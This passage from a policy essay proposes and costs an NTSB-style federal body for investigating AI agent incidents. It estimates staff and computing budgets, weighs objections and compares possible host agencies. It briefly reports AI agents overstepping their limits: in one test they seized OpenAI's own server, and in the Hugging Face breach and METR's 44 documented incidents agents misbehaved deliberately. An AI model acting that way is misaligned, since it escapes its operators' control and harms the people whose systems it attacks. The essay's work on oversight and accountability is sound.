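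The behavior arose during a test, but Moran's exemption covers only behavior that a test was designed to elicit, and nobody designed ExploitGym to make agents seize OpenAI's own server. A more serious obstacle is that the Commerce Department would first have had to designate the unreleased prototype, or a class of models that included it, as covered. Even then, a report would not have stopped the attack by itself, because somebody in the department would have had to understand it and call OpenAI within hours.

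### Caseload and cost

Public figures allow a rough estimate of a dedicated body's cost. METR's May 2026 report documented 44 agent incidents, and the six-day outside inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 worth of computing. The estimate below treats those 44 incidents as one year's total and assumes that a quarter of them deserve a public factual account within a month. Four of those would go on to a full investigation lasting another six months, using five times as much computing as the OpenAI inquiry.

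| Stage | Cases a year | Investigators for each | Investigator-years | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 44 | 2 for a week | 1.8 | None |
| Factual account | 11 | 5 for a month | 4.6 | $4.4 million |
| Full investigation | 4 | 8 for six months | 16.0 | $8.0 million |
| Total | | | 22.4 | $12.4 million |

Suppose that each investigator needs one colleague in support, such as a lawyer, a security engineer or an editor. The body would then have about 45 staff. The NTSB's funding works out at about $326,000 for each full-time post ($145 million divided by 445), so the yearly cost would be

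45 × $326,000 + $12.4 million ≈ $27 million.

Staff pay accounts for about 74 percent of the NTSB's funding. If the AI body paid its staff twice as much to compete with developers, its total budget would rise to about $38 million. That is between two and three times the Chemical Safety Board's $14.4 million budget and roughly a quarter of the NTSB's.

The number of incidents is the weakest input. METR counted deliberate misbehavior by agents, so its total leaves out ordinary malfunctions, and some of the 44 may be too minor to matter. Developers that search harder will also find more incidents. If the true number were 440 and the body still opened only 11 accounts and four full investigations, screening would take about 18 investigator-years instead of two, and the total cost would be $38 million at NTSB pay or $57 million at double pay. The body could control most of its costs by choosing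 its cases, as the NTSB does with highway crashes. Eleven cases a year is close to the ten or so that Knake and colleagues expected for a cyber board.

Computing costs are also uncertain because the estimate leaves out retraining experiments. For a leading model, a single one of these might cost more than everything else in the table. OpenAI voluntarily supplied the computing for the 2026 inquiry free of charge. Congress could require developers to do the same, which would cut the body's budget by $12.4 million.

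### The case against a new body

An agency costing $27 million to $57 million a year would be small by federal standards, but it could still face cuts. Congress has considered deep cuts even to the smaller Chemical Safety Board. Opponents could also ask why taxpayers should pay to explain the failures of some of the richest companies in the world. A levy on developers would answer that objection, but the agency's income should not depend on any company's consent.

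Duplication is a more substantial complaint. After the Hugging Face breach, both companies published their own accounts, and METR and Redwood Research published an outside one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI responded by pointing to its own investigation and report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*.

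Several parties are already asking about the same events, and a new board would add another set of demands. But none of the existing parties is responsible for establishing the cause and publishing it. The FTC, a consumer protection agency, subpoenaed marketing materials and privacy policies as well as records of the incidents. A Senate subcommittee can hold a revealing hearing and then move on to another subject. A board with first claim on the evidence, as the NTSB has, could reduce the duplication by putting one factual record in a public docket for everyone to use.

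The shortage of experts is harder to answer. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He was arguing for testing before release, but an investigation body would recruit from the same small group. Even about 22 investigators would be hard to hire, because they must understand how developers train leading models, and people who do can earn far more at the developers.

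The BRIDGE AI Act, which House Republicans introduced alongside the ROOT CAUSE Act, would have CISA recruit AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and private companies under a pilot program. An investigation body could borrow specialists in the same way for a single case, if it excluded anyone with an interest in the result. AI agents could also do much of the reading, as they did at OpenAI, although people would have to check their work. None of this would increase the number of experts, and those who joined the body would be unavailable to developers' safety teams or testing institutes.

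Critics of earlier proposals also doubted that a board could work fast enough. In R Street Institute's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?*, Tatyana Bolton, a former CISA official, argued that "the timelines alone would make a 'cyber NTSB' almost impossible". She wanted the government to settle the basics first, starting with who does what after an incident. Publishing findings in stages would partly address the objection about speed.

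A board also does not need emergency powers, because another agency could hold them. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against dangerous AI systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Bolton's point about the basics still holds, because if nobody has to report incidents to an investigation body, it will spend its first years learning about them from the news.

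### A new agency or an existing one

Extending an existing agency would be quicker and cheaper, since it already has offices, lawyers, secure computers and a payroll. Four agencies are plausible candidates, and each would have to give up or acquire something important.

The NTSB has the right investigative habits and much of the legal authority needed to investigate AI incidents, including control over testing and access to companies' internal reviews. None of the 2026 proposals would use it. However, it already has a heavy caseload for its size and would have to hire almost all its AI specialists from outside. It might be better suited to training a new body than to investigating AI incidents itself, and Congress could pay for a few of its investigators to work at the new body during its first year.

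CISA, the agency chosen in the ROOT CAUSE Act, has expertise in computer intrusions. But House Democrats say the Trump administration has "fired, sidelined, or pushed out" nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of the agency's workforce, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. They have a political interest in the number, but even a smaller loss would leave CISA with few people to spare. It also relies on companies' goodwill for much of its other work, which is why a trade group opposed giving its last review board subpoena power.

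NIST has technical standing but little experience of compelling anyone. Besides Warner's database, it could acquire a voluntary program for reporting AI flaws under the House Science Committee's *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Both jobs suit it, but demanding records from a company while asking for its help with a voluntary standard would probably damage NIST's relationship with that company as both investigator and standards partner.

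The FTC can already compel evidence, but it also punishes companies. Engineers would have a strong reason to say as little as possible to an investigator whose colleagues might sue their employer.

A separate body avoids these conflicts, but it starts more slowly and has a small budget with few defenders. Congress can reduce these disadvantages by having an existing department supply the offices and payroll, while the law lets the board alone decide which cases to take, when to use subpoenas and whether to publish. The NTSB began this way, inside the Department of Transportation. The ROOT CAUSE Act could be a similar start if its sponsors added subpoena power and a right to publish without CISA's approval, and widened its scope beyond hacking.

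Whichever host Congress chose, the body would need reports of incidents, which Moran's bill could supply. The bill allows the Commerce Department to share reports with other agencies under the same restrictions on use. Investigators could treat a confidential report as a lead, subpoena the underlying logs and transcripts, and publish what they learned from those records without publishing the report. The developer would keep the protection that had made it willing to write candidly.
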